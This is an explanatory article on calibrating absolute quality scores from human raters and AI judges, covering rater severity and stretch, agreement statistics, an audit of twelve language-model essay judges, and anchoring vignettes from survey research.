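# Making absolute quality scores comparable across human and AI raters

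## What an absolute score contains

An absolute score is a rating of one piece of work on a fixed scale, such as 7 out of 10 for an essay or 4 out of 5 for the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply. In a comparison, someone instead picks the better of two pieces. Teachers, examiners and grant panels have long given absolute scores, and language models now give them to student essays, exam answers and the output of other AI models. A rater is any person or AI model that assigns scores, and an AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to score work.

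Raters use scales differently. If one rater's 7 means the same as another's 5, their scores need a common scale before anyone can safely apply a single pass mark or track the scores over time. Educational testing has the longest experience with this problem. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces it to 1845, when the American school reformer Horace Mann tried to standardize oral exams so that results depended less on the topic and the examiner. The methods testing specialists have developed since then start from a model of what goes into a score.

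### Shift, stretch and error

The simplest model is a straight line:

score = a + b × quality + error

Quality here means latent quality, the unobserved merit that the score is meant to measure. The numbers a and b are specific to each rater. Raising a moves all of that rater's scores up by the same amount. The stretch, b, is the difference between a rater's scores for two pieces whose quality differs by one point. Error covers everything else, such as an examiner's tiredness or the random sampling a language model uses to produce text.

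Averaging repeated scores from one rater reduces the random error but does not change a or b. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI judges score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, and found that repetition made the scores more stable but no closer to the human reference.

Take five answers of quality 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. A human rater reports exactly those numbers (a = 0, b = 1, no error). An AI judge reports 5 + 0.5 × quality.

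| Quality | Human score | AI judge's score | AI judge's score minus 2.5 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

The judge's mean score is 7.5 and the human's is 5. Severity is how low a rater scores compared with other raters of the same work, so the judge is 2.5 points less severe than the human. Subtracting 2.5 from each of the judge's scores makes the means equal but leaves the weakest answer 1.5 points too high and the strongest 1.5 points too low, because the judge's stretch is half the human's. The gap between the two raters is 5 − 0.5 × quality, which is 4 points at quality 2 and 1 point at quality 8. A single figure for severity therefore depends on which answers were rated. If their average quality were 8, the same judge would look only 1 point less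 severe than the human.

### Thresholds

Most scales allow only whole numbers, so each rater has thresholds, the levels of quality at which the rater moves from one score to the next. Suppose both raters in the example round to the nearest whole number. The human's thresholds for scores of 7, 8 and 9 are then at quality 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5. The AI judge's are at quality 3, 5 and 7, where its own line reaches 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5. Severity now shows in where the thresholds lie, and stretch in how closely they are spaced. A score of 7 means a quality between 6.5 and 7.5 if it comes from the human, but between 3 and 5 if it comes from the judge.

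A real rater's thresholds can be unevenly spaced. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) describes centrality, a preference for the middle of the scale. For example, a rater might give only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Such a rater's outer thresholds are so extreme that hardly any work crosses them. No single pair of a and b can describe a rater who spreads out middling work as usual but almost never gives a top score.

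To bring in error, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the probability of scoring at or above each level. In its simplest form:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − threshold for k))

A piece whose quality is exactly at the threshold has an even chance of reaching score k. Quality is measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds. A piece one logit above the threshold has a 73% chance, and a piece two logits above has an 88% chance. The straight line is still widely used because it is easier to work with. Stanford AIMS Lab considers it usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced categories.

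### Why correlation misses severity

Researchers often validate an AI judge by correlating its scores with human ones. Pearson's correlation, r, subtracts each rater's mean and then divides by each rater's spread. In the example, subtracting the mean removes a and leaves −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 for the human and −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5 for the judge. Dividing by the spread removes b and makes the two lists identical, so r equals 1. Any straight-line relationship between the two sets of scores would give the same result if its slope were positive.

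Several recent papers on AI judges show that correlation with human scores does not measure how lenient or severe a judge is. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), on monitoring AI risk, notes that moving every case up one level still gives a correlation of 1. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, notes that a judge with a constant strictness offset can keep a high r while its scores are far from the human scale. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, although the most lenient and the most severe were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000.

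Absolute agreement is a stricter demand: raters should give the same piece the same number. Consistency asks only that they keep the pieces in the same order and the same distance apart. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes in a version for each. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, split the variance of the scores into a part due to real differences between pieces, a part due to the raters' biases and a part due to noise:

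ICC for absolute agreement = pieces / (pieces + raters + noise)

ICC for consistency = pieces / (pieces + noise)

For the five answers, the estimated variances are 2.5 for pieces, 3 for raters and 0.625 for noise, which gives .41 for absolute agreement and .80 for consistency. Liljequist and colleagues take a consistency value well above the absolute one as a sign of bias, and advise reporting both when bias is present. However, the example contains no random error. The 0.625 comes entirely from the difference in stretch, which these formulas count as noise because they have no separate term for it.

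Kappa is the usual statistic for agreement on categorical scores. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the agreement expected if two raters each assigned their usual mix of scores at random. It counts a 6 and a 7 as the same amount of disagreement as a 6 and a 1. Weighted kappa weights each disagreement by its distance on the scale. Quadratically weighted kappa uses the square of that distance, which makes it an estimate of the intraclass correlation.

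| Statistic | AI judge as it stands | After subtracting 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | .80 | .80 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | .41 | .83 |
| Cohen's kappa (half-points as categories) | −.09 | .17 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | .36 | .80 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 2.5 | 0.8 |

After the subtraction the two ICCs are nearly equal, which would ordinarily suggest that no bias remains, but the scores at both ends are still off by 1.5. Weighted kappa does react to severity, but a low value has several possible causes. Sunkavalli points out that a judge with a kappa of .30 could be 30 points above the human scale or 190 below it. Any agreement statistic must therefore be reported with the mean difference, and preferably with the difference at several levels of quality.

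Studies differ in how they measure agreement between AI and human raters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) screens AI judges by correlation and then by Cohen's kappa, accepting as human-like those whose average kappa falls within one standard deviation of the human mean. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses the absolute-agreement ICC among human graders but the consistency ICC for AI models against the human consensus, on the grounds that simple addition can correct a constant offset. This correction works only if the offset really is constant and someone has measured it. Using different ICCs also makes the two figures hard to compare, because only the human figure is lowered by differences in severity.

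### The identification problem

All of these statistics need two raters who have scored the same work. Suppose instead that the human scores one set of answers, with a mean of 5, and the AI judge scores another, with a mean of 7.5. The sets may be equally good, with the judge 2.5 points more lenient than the human. Or both raters may use the scale the same way, and the judge's set may be 2.5 points better. The judge could also be 1 point stricter than the human, and its set 3.5 points better. If the judge's scores are also half as spread out, its stretch may be half the human's, or the answers it scored may be more alike in quality. Collecting more scores of the same kind does not help, because all of these explanations would still fit equally well.

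Medical schools face this problem in clinical exams, where examiners at one site never see another site's students. Yeates and McCray (2024) explain in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* that scores can be much the same at a site with able students and strict examiners as at a site with weaker students and lenient examiners.

*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) gives the mathematics for a model with shifts only, in which each score is the value of the piece plus the rater's bias plus error. Adding a constant to every value and subtracting it from every bias leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The raters and pieces form a network, with a line from each rater to each piece that rater scored. If a path along these lines leads from any rater to any other, only one constant is free, and a convention can fix it, such as requiring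 the biases to average zero. If the network falls into separate parts, each part has its own free constant and no comparison across parts is possible. The human and the AI judge therefore don't need to score any of the same answers if a second human scores some from each set. When raters also differ in stretch, the shared pieces must differ in quality, because the gap between raters at one quality level isn't enough to separate a from b.

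Scores from raters who judge the same work can show how the raters differ from one another, but not whether all of them are too generous, because a constant common to every rater remains undetermined. Liljequist and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every rater's bias leaves every ICC unchanged. Sunkavalli takes human scores as the zero point, which is a decision about whose standard to adopt.

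### What can supply the link

Testing specialists face the same problem when they compare scores from two versions of an exam. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives a hypothetical example in which the mean score rises from 27 to 30 between two years that used different versions. Either an easier exam or more able students could explain the rise. The standard remedies also work for raters if each rater is treated as a version of the exam.

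The most direct way to compare raters' scales is to have the raters score the same work. The equivalent for exams is to give everyone both versions, which doubles the testing time. With an AI judge, the extra scoring usually adds little expense, because the judge can score work that humans have already scored, and Sunkavalli's 110,571 scoring calls cost only about $460. The method assumes that raters treat the shared pieces as they treat the rest, and that the order of scoring has no effect.

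When full overlap is impossible, a smaller shared set can serve as an anchor. In an example from Kolen, one group averages 72 on the first version of a test and another averages 77 on the second, while on the questions common to both versions they get 65% and 75% right. The second group's lead is larger on the shared questions than on the whole test, which suggests that its version was harder despite the higher average. The shared set has to resemble the full set. In another of his examples, two groups both average 75% overall but have opposite strengths on two types of question, and an anchor drawn three-quarters from one type makes them look 5 points apart. Similarly, an AI judge that is lenient only on short answers would look lenient in general if the shared set were mostly short answers.

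A small anchor also adds noise. Yeates and McCray simulated exams in which examiners at different sites all scored a few of the same videos. Adjusting for examiner differences cut the error by up to 71% when the sites differed greatly in severity, but barely helped or made scores worse when they did not differ.

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of hypothetical cases that every rater scores. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced them for surveys. The method assumes that raters understand each description in the same way and score it as they score real cases.

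Randomly assigning answers to two raters makes it possible to compare their severity even if they score no answers in common. The two sets of answers have the same expected quality, so the difference between the mean scores estimates the difference in severity. This estimate is less precise than one based on shared answers. For answers as varied as the five in the example, 50 per rater would give a standard error of about 0.32 points, compared with 0.14 if both raters scored the same 50.

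An outside criterion is a separate measure of quality that exists for both sets, such as the share of automatic tests that a program passes. It must measure the same quality that the raters score, and its relationship to that quality must be the same in both sets. If the raters reward readability, a test suite that doesn't measure it is a poor way to link their scores.

Some panels skip all of this and shift each rater's scores to a common mean. MacKay and colleagues object that one rater's batch may really be better than another's. Shifting the scores assumes that items were assigned to raters at random, but these panels did not randomize the assignment.

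### When comparability matters

Pass/fail decisions require absolute agreement between raters, at least near the pass mark. With a pass mark of 6, the human in the example passes two of the five answers and the AI judge passes all five. Subtracting 2.5 from the judge's scores leaves it passing only one. In Sunkavalli's data, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all essays passed by the human reference but failed by Amazon's Nova Lite scores. For this reason, *BenGER* reports a separate kappa for the pass/fail decision.

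Tracking quality over time requires a fixed scale. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge lowered the scores of the same Brazilian essays by 133 points, which a school would read as a decline in writing. Rescaling every year's scores to the same mean would hide the drop, along with any real change in the students' writing.

Pooling raters' scores is risky when different raters score different pieces. The AI judge gives an answer of quality 6 the same score, 8, that the human gives an answer of quality 8. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors with widely differing biases, with two scores per piece on a 100-point scale. Simple averages missed the true values by about 10 points. Reducing that error to 6 points took more than six assessors per piece with simple averaging, but two or three with a method that estimated each assessor's bias. If every rater scores every piece,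 differences in severity don't affect the ranking, though a rater with a larger stretch has more influence on it.

A ranking from one rater is enough for choosing the best of several drafts, or for ordering AI systems that the same judge has scored. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for ratings of photographs, where consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest but a preset cut-off requires absolute agreement. The rater must still apply the same scale across the whole set, and a rater whose severity changes with the kind of work does not. Coarse scales also lose part of the order. When the AI judge in the example rounds to whole numbers, the answers of quality 5 and 6 both receive an 8.

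## How far human and AI raters differ in severity

Sunkavalli audited twelve AI judges by having them all score the same essays, so differences between judges cannot come from the essays they received. The judges were six versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of Amazon's Nova, two of Meta's Llama, and Qwen3 32B. The panel included no OpenAI or Google models.

The 977 Brazilian essays are practice answers for the ENEM, a national school-leaving exam. The ENEM awards up to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies, for a total out of 1,000. The 1,400 English essays come from a second collection, ASAP, and respond to four prompts. Two trained human raters had already scored each one. The judges used a written rubric, scored each essay at least three times, and could not reason in writing before giving a score. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through, so only eleven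 judges scored the English essays.

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, and reports both the predictions that failed and those that held. But Sunkavalli is the audit's only author and runs the version-control system that holds the proof that the plan came first.

### The Brazilian essays

Eleven of the twelve judges scored the Brazilian essays lower than the human reference did.

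| AI judge | Brazilian essays: points above or below the human reference | Brazilian essays: correlation with human scores | English essays: average difference from trained humans, as % of score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −21.7 |
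| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18.4 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 219 points, or about 44 points per competency, which is more than a full step on the exam's scale. Someone choosing a judge by correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, one of the three most severe. The gap depended little on which essays were used. When Sunkavalli recalculated it on random resamples of the essays, 95% of the results fell between 212 and 226 points.

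The zero point is much less certain. The human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and the collection has one set of scores per essay, with no record of who awarded them or how the evaluators worked. Sonnet 4.6's −189 could therefore reflect a severe judge, lenient scoring by the websites, or both. This doesn't affect comparisons among the judges, because measuring each judge against the panel's own average leaves their order unchanged and the spread at 219 points.

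Rewording the Portuguese rubric also had little effect on the order of the judges. Sunkavalli measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was .89, equivalent to 3 of the 55 pairs of judges switching order.

### Trained humans as a yardstick

On all four English essay prompts, every AI judge gave a lower average score than the two trained human raters. The gap between the most lenient and the most severe AI judge was 15–33% of the score range, depending on the prompt, while the two humans were 0.7–1.0% apart.

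Comparing those ranges directly exaggerates the contrast, because a range tends to widen as raters are added. If severity follows a normal distribution, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations for two raters and 3.2 for eleven. On average, eleven humans from the same population as the original two would therefore have a range almost three times as wide.

The standard deviation does not grow with the number of raters as the range does. For two raters, it is the difference between their mean scores divided by √2. On the first English prompt, the judges' range is about 47 times the gap between the human raters, but their standard deviation is 14.6 times the humans', calculated from Sunkavalli's unrounded figures (about 7.7% of the score range against 0.5%). For the other three prompts, the ratio of standard deviations is 11.0, 7.6 and 8.7.

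Even these ratios are rough, because the human figure for each prompt comes from a single difference between two raters. The humans had also trained for the task, whereas the judges had only a rubric. Comparing the judges with untrained humans might give quite different ratios.

The order of the judges was also less stable in English. The orders before and after the rubric was reworded had a tau of .56, equivalent to 12 of the 55 pairs of judges changing places. The spread in severity on the first prompt was still 26% of the score range, down from 33%. The evidence that the judges differ greatly is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which one is the most severe in English.

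### Repeated scoring

Sunkavalli divided the variance in the Brazilian scores into six components to see where the differences came from. The square root of each component is its typical size in points.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Typical size in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay prompt | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Essays on the same prompt | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Judge's overall severity | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
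| Judge's severity on a particular prompt | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |
| Judge's view of a particular essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |

The shares depend partly on Sunkavalli's decision to sample essays from across the whole range of human scores. A random sample would probably have contained more middling essays and given different shares.

Averaging several scores from one judge reduces only the last component. With one score per essay, the four components that involve the judge add up to a variance of 9,641, so a typical judge's score is about 98 points from the average that a large panel of such judges would give. With three scores per essay, the last component falls to 626 and the typical distance to 92 points. With unlimited repetition, the distance would still be 88 points.

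Sunkavalli measures self-consistency by dividing the essay variance by the sum of that variance and the repetition noise. Like correlation, this measure does not reflect severity. Nine judges reached .80 with one score per essay, and the other three needed two scores.

Much of the repetition noise also came from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7. Lowering it to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the noise, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

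Sunkavalli predicted that the best AI judges would come as close to human scores as a second trained human does. On the English essays, this held for only one of the four prompts, where Qwen3 32B had a typical error of 2.63 points, compared with 2.74 between the humans. On another prompt, the best judge's error was 3.54 points, nearly twice the humans' 1.88. Part of such error is a difference in severity, which calibration against human-scored essays can largely remove, but differences specific to individual essays remain.

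### Do AI judges compress the scale?

A judge with a small stretch would score weak essays too high and strong ones too low. The Brazilian scores seem at first to show this pattern. The judges averaged 62 points above the human reference on the fifth of essays that humans scored lowest, and 216 points below it on the fifth that humans scored highest.

Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern without any compression. Some essays get a top human score partly because of a lucky error in the scoring, and a second rater is unlikely to repeat the error. For two raters with the same severity and stretch,

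expected second score − mean = reliability × (first score − mean)

where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If it is .6, essays that the first rater puts 20 points above the mean will average only 12 points above it with the second. The second rater then looks 8 points too severe on these essays and, by the same arithmetic, 8 points too lenient on essays 20 points below the mean. Grouping the essays by the second rater's scores instead would make the first rater look like the one compressing the scale.

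To remove the effect of regression to the mean, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first human's score, then measured the gap between each judge's score and the second human's. Regression to the mean affects both of those scores alike, so it cancels out of the gap as long as the two humans' errors are independent. If a judge compresses the scale, the gap should still move from positive toward negative as essay quality rises.

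All eleven judges showed this compression on two of the four prompts. The median slope was 14% of the score range on one and 27% on the other. A third prompt showed no compression. On the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the median slope was 8% in the opposite direction. Compression therefore occurs on some tasks but not all, and the Brazilian figures of +62 and −216 are best read as upper limits.

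The slopes that remained could also have a cause other than a small stretch. A judge might spread its scores as widely as the humans do but reward partly different qualities. It would then not give its highest scores to the essays the humans rated highest, so its average for those essays would still be lower than the humans' average. Multiplying the judge's scores by a larger number would spread them out more without changing which qualities it rewards.

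### New versions of the same model

The audit includes five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company. On the Brazilian essays, Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, and its scores then fell 133 points with version 4.6. Claude Opus became 19 points more severe from 4.5 to 4.6, and Llama became 71 points more severe from 3.3 to 4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite.

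To test whether chance could explain the shifts, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the sign of the difference between versions on individual essays and recorded the largest average shift this produced across the five pairs. All five real shifts exceeded the 99% limit of these random results. The direction of the shift varied even within Claude Sonnet, so one upgrade doesn't predict the next. The largest Sonnet shift also did not carry over to English, where version 4.6 was on average slightly less severe than 4.5.

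Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same while severity changed, in which case anyone who monitored only agreement would have missed the change. A change in kappa can therefore warn that a judge has changed, and scoring a small fixed set of essays with both versions shows whether the judge became more severe or more lenient.

All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, which can change the software around a model as well as the model itself. The shifts therefore can't be attributed to the models alone, though they do describe the services a school would use.

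### Other studies of essay scoring

A smaller study is less conclusive about whether AI judges vary more than people. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) had ten language models and two certified human raters score 120 essays by 30 American college students. The students wrote the essays for tasks from the AP Chinese exam, an American test of college-level Chinese. The models ranged from ChatGPT 3.5 to Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1, and one of the human raters first gave them scored examples and guidance. The researchers then estimated each rater's severity in logits, where higher numbers mean greater severity.

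For the overall scores, the models ranged from −0.37 (ChatGPT 3.5) to +1.25 (Gemini 2.0), and the humans were at −0.81 and −0.20. Sunkavalli's comparison of standard deviations gives nearly equal values for these estimates, about 0.48 for the models and 0.43 for the humans. When the same raters scored three separate traits of the same essays, the two humans were only 0.08 logits apart, and the models' standard deviation was about six times theirs. Such a large change shows that a comparison with only two humans is weak evidence. It also calls for caution about the ratios of 8 to 15 in Sunkavalli's audit, although the human raters there were close together on all four prompts.

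Both humans were more lenient than all ten models in the trait scores. Gemini 2.0 was the most severe model in both analyses, but 30 students are too few to establish a ranking. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, warns against using the results to rank the models.

Consistency is separate from average severity. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two trained humans with seven AI raters on the same exam's writing tasks. The humans' scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability.

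Other findings differ on whether AI is generally more severe than people. A journal paper covered in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) found that generative AI tools such as ChatGPT gave higher marks on average than humans did. In *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper on an English language arts assessment, a language model was about as severe overall as a human expert. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found fairly weak agreement between human grades and those from GPT and Llama models, and the agreement varied with the characteristics of the essay. Outside education, *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found differences in severity between nine language models and people rating hate speech.

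An average across many studies can hide these differences. *Differences between human and AI scoring* (Li, Xiao and Mao, 2026) combined 21 studies of English tests and found no significant average difference between AI and human scores, but the results varied greatly between studies. Many of the systems were older programs built specifically for scoring. Several of these gave higher average scores than humans did, while language models gave lower ones in at least five entries in the data. Opposite biases like these partly cancel in an average. Two pairs of entries also list identical means, standard deviations and sample sizes, so the analysis may have counted some results twice.

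University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) covers the most recent models in this group of studies. Researchers there and at two other British universities tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 undergraduate psychology essays. On average, every model marked essays several points lower than humans did when the human mark was 75 out of 100, and several points higher when it was 50. Human and AI marks were closest between the upper 50s and the low 60s. Because the researchers grouped the essays by human mark, regression to the mean would create some of this pattern even if the models were perfectly calibrated. The universities had moderated the human marks, which should reduce the error in them but wouldn't eliminate it.

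The three models' marks were much closer to one another than to the human marks, whereas the models in Sunkavalli's panel disagreed widely. The choice of prompts may explain part of this difference. The Cambridge team tried several prompts for each model on 153 of the essays and kept the most accurate, and some described the expected distribution of marks. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), which used the same three models, concludes that agreement with human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. In the Cambridge study, the models matched the human degree class for 63% of essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect that the range of marks explains this, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. A judge that gives nearly every essay a middling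 mark will agree with humans more often where most of the human marks are also middling.

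## Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes began as a way to correct survey answers that ranked countries in the wrong order. In 2002, surveys for the World Health Organization in two provinces of China and three of Mexico measured political efficacy by asking people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office in a free and fair election, while China had only limited forms of local democracy. Yet the 430 Chinese respondents reported having more say than the 551 Mexicans.

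The surveys also asked everyone to rate five invented people on the same scale. All five lack clean drinking water. King and colleagues ordered them from most to least say:

- Alison and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks set to win.
- Imelda and her neighbors are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties.
- Jane could vote for an opposition party that has promised to help, but the government is certain to win.
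- Toshiro's local leaders could act, but they put industrial development first.
- Moses cannot vote, believes that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

Moses, the character in the vignette, has the same say in government whether a Chinese or a Mexican respondent reads about him, so a systematic difference in how the two groups rate him should come from how they use the scale. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents scored themselves lower than Moses. After King and colleagues adjusted for scale use, the Mexicans scored higher than the Chinese. King and colleagues had no objective measure of political efficacy to check this against, so the case for the correction rests on the known difference between the two political systems.

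### Replacing a score with a position

The simplest correction discards the score and keeps only its position among the scores that the same rater gave to the vignettes. Two vignettes create five positions:

1. below the lower vignette
2. equal to the lower vignette
3. between the two
4. equal to the higher vignette
5. above the higher vignette

Each additional vignette adds two positions. In the running example, the human reports quality exactly and the AI judge reports 5 + 0.5 × quality. Suppose both raters score two vignettes, of quality 2 and 6, and a target answer of quality 5.

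| Rater | Lower vignette (quality 2) | Higher vignette (quality 6) | Target (quality 5) | Position of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| AI judge | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 3 |

The two raters' scores for the target are 2.5 points apart, but both put it in position 3. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the judge's severity or stretch. It works even if the judge's scale is unevenly spaced, as long as better work always gets a higher score.

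The recoding loses detail, because position 3 covers everything between quality 2 and quality 6. Vignettes therefore help only where they separate targets from one another. King and colleagues usually used five to seven, but found that two or three gave much of the benefit if they were close to the levels respondents reported for themselves. For a pass/fail decision, the most useful vignette is at the pass mark. With a pass mark of 6, the judge's 7.5 would pass an answer that the human fails. But both raters put that answer below the vignette of quality 6, so both fail it if passing requires a rating at least as high as the vignette's.

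If the straight-line model holds, the vignettes also give distances:

(target − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

This is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75 for the human and (7.5 − 6) / (8 − 6) = 0.75 for the judge. Both put the target three-quarters of the way from quality 2 to quality 6, at quality 5. Subtracting removes a, and dividing removes b. Calibration questions build on the same idea.

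Rounding can distort the recoding even when the raters agree completely about quality. If the judge can give only whole numbers, its 7.5 for the target rounds to 8, the same as its score for the higher vignette. The target is then in position 4 for the judge but position 3 for the human. Such ties are especially common when a rater gives most good work the top score.

### Ties and misordered vignettes

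Raters also give two vignettes the same score, or score the worse one higher. The target's position can then be uncertain.

| Lower vignette | Higher vignette | Target | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 to 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 to 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 to 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

In the fifth row, the target scores below the vignette that should be worse, which implies position 1, and above the vignette that should be better, which implies position 5. The scores therefore don't rule out any position. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2006) covers all 13 possible orders of two vignettes and a target. Nine give a single position, and the other four give a range.

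Misordering can be very common. In *anchors*, a guide to software for the method, Wand, King and Lau use a survey that asked 3,500 people how freely they could express themselves without fear of the government. It included six vignettes but only five possible answers, so respondents had to give at least two vignettes the same answer. Only 773 people used two or more different answers and never reversed the intended order.

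The vignettes caused some of the reversals. The researchers had ranked a woman who often criticizes the government in newspapers as freer than a man who shares his views with anyone who will listen. Of the respondents, 24% agreed, 32% ranked the man as freer, and 44% gave both the same score. Swapping the researchers' order for this pair and one other raised the number of respondents with no reversals from 773 to 1,246.

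Analysts can drop cases that have a range of possible positions, but that distorts the results unless the remaining cases are typical. King and colleagues originally split each of these cases equally among its possible positions, a method King called "wrong, but simple" in *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses* (2007).

King and Wand developed a model, the censored ordered probit, that uses respondents' characteristics to predict how likely each position is. Suppose it gives someone a 10% chance of position 2, 20% of position 3 and 30% of position 4. If that person's scores narrow the position only to the range 2 to 4, the person counts as one-sixth of a case in position 2, a third in position 3 and half in position 4. Analysts can also concentrate the uncertain cases in as few positions as possible, to find the least the vignettes might distinguish between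 people. When Wand and colleagues compared East Asia with Oceania, these four approaches gave quite different results.

### Modeling the thresholds

King and colleagues also offer a statistical version that estimates the thresholds directly. It extends the ordered probit, a standard model for answers in ordered categories, by letting thresholds differ between respondents:

perceived own level = μᵢ + error, where μᵢ = βXᵢ

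perceived level of vignette j = θⱼ + error

score = k if the perceived level lies between τᵢ,ₖ₋₁ and τᵢ,ₖ

τᵢ,₁ = γ₁Vᵢ, and τᵢ,ₖ = τᵢ,ₖ₋₁ + e^(γₖVᵢ) for each higher threshold

μᵢ is the actual level of respondent i, and τᵢ,ₖ is that respondent's threshold between scores k and k + 1. X stands for characteristics that may affect the actual level, such as country, age and education, and V for characteristics that may affect scale use. X and V can contain the same characteristics. The errors are normally distributed. The thresholds stay in order because e raised to any power is positive. The model estimates β, γ and θ together. When several questions measure the same thing, it also adds a random term to μᵢ for differences between people that X does not capture.

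Without vignettes, the identification problem remains, because a high average score in China could come from either a high μ or low thresholds. Vignettes separate the two explanations because θⱼ is the same for everyone, so only a difference in thresholds can make Chinese respondents rate Moses systematically higher than Mexican respondents do.

Controlling for age, sex and education, an ordered probit without the vignettes put the Chinese respondents 0.67 units above the Mexicans. One unit is the standard deviation of the error in respondents' perception of their own level. Adding the vignettes put the Chinese 0.36 units below the Mexicans. In the model, the reversal comes from lower thresholds in China, where, for example, the threshold between "no say" and "little say" was 1.06 units lower than in Mexico.

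This version doesn't require everyone to rate the vignettes, since a random subsample can show how each type of respondent uses the scale. It also treats some ties and reversals as random error instead of reducing them to a range. But V must include the right characteristics, and respondents who share those characteristics get the same thresholds. Giving each rater separate thresholds would require V to identify each rater and every rater to score the vignettes. In 1,000 simulated data sets, King and colleagues recovered the true values almost exactly, but they had generated the data from the same model.

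A comparison with an eye test is better evidence. Surveys in China and Slovakia asked people how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across the road, and half of the respondents also rated eight vignettes about eyesight. An ordinary ordered probit showed no clear difference in vision between the countries. The vignette model estimated vision to be 0.46 units worse in China, and a standard eye chart also showed worse vision there. The chart and the model use different units, so the chart supports the direction of the correction but not its size.

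### Testing the two assumptions

Response consistency means that each rater uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the target. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* suggests that conscientious people might judge their own health by a different standard than they use for other people's, in which case response consistency would fail.

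Vignette equivalence means that all raters perceive the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. King and colleagues found that this can easily fail. They considered describing a healthy person as someone who could run 20 km, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone willing to run that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

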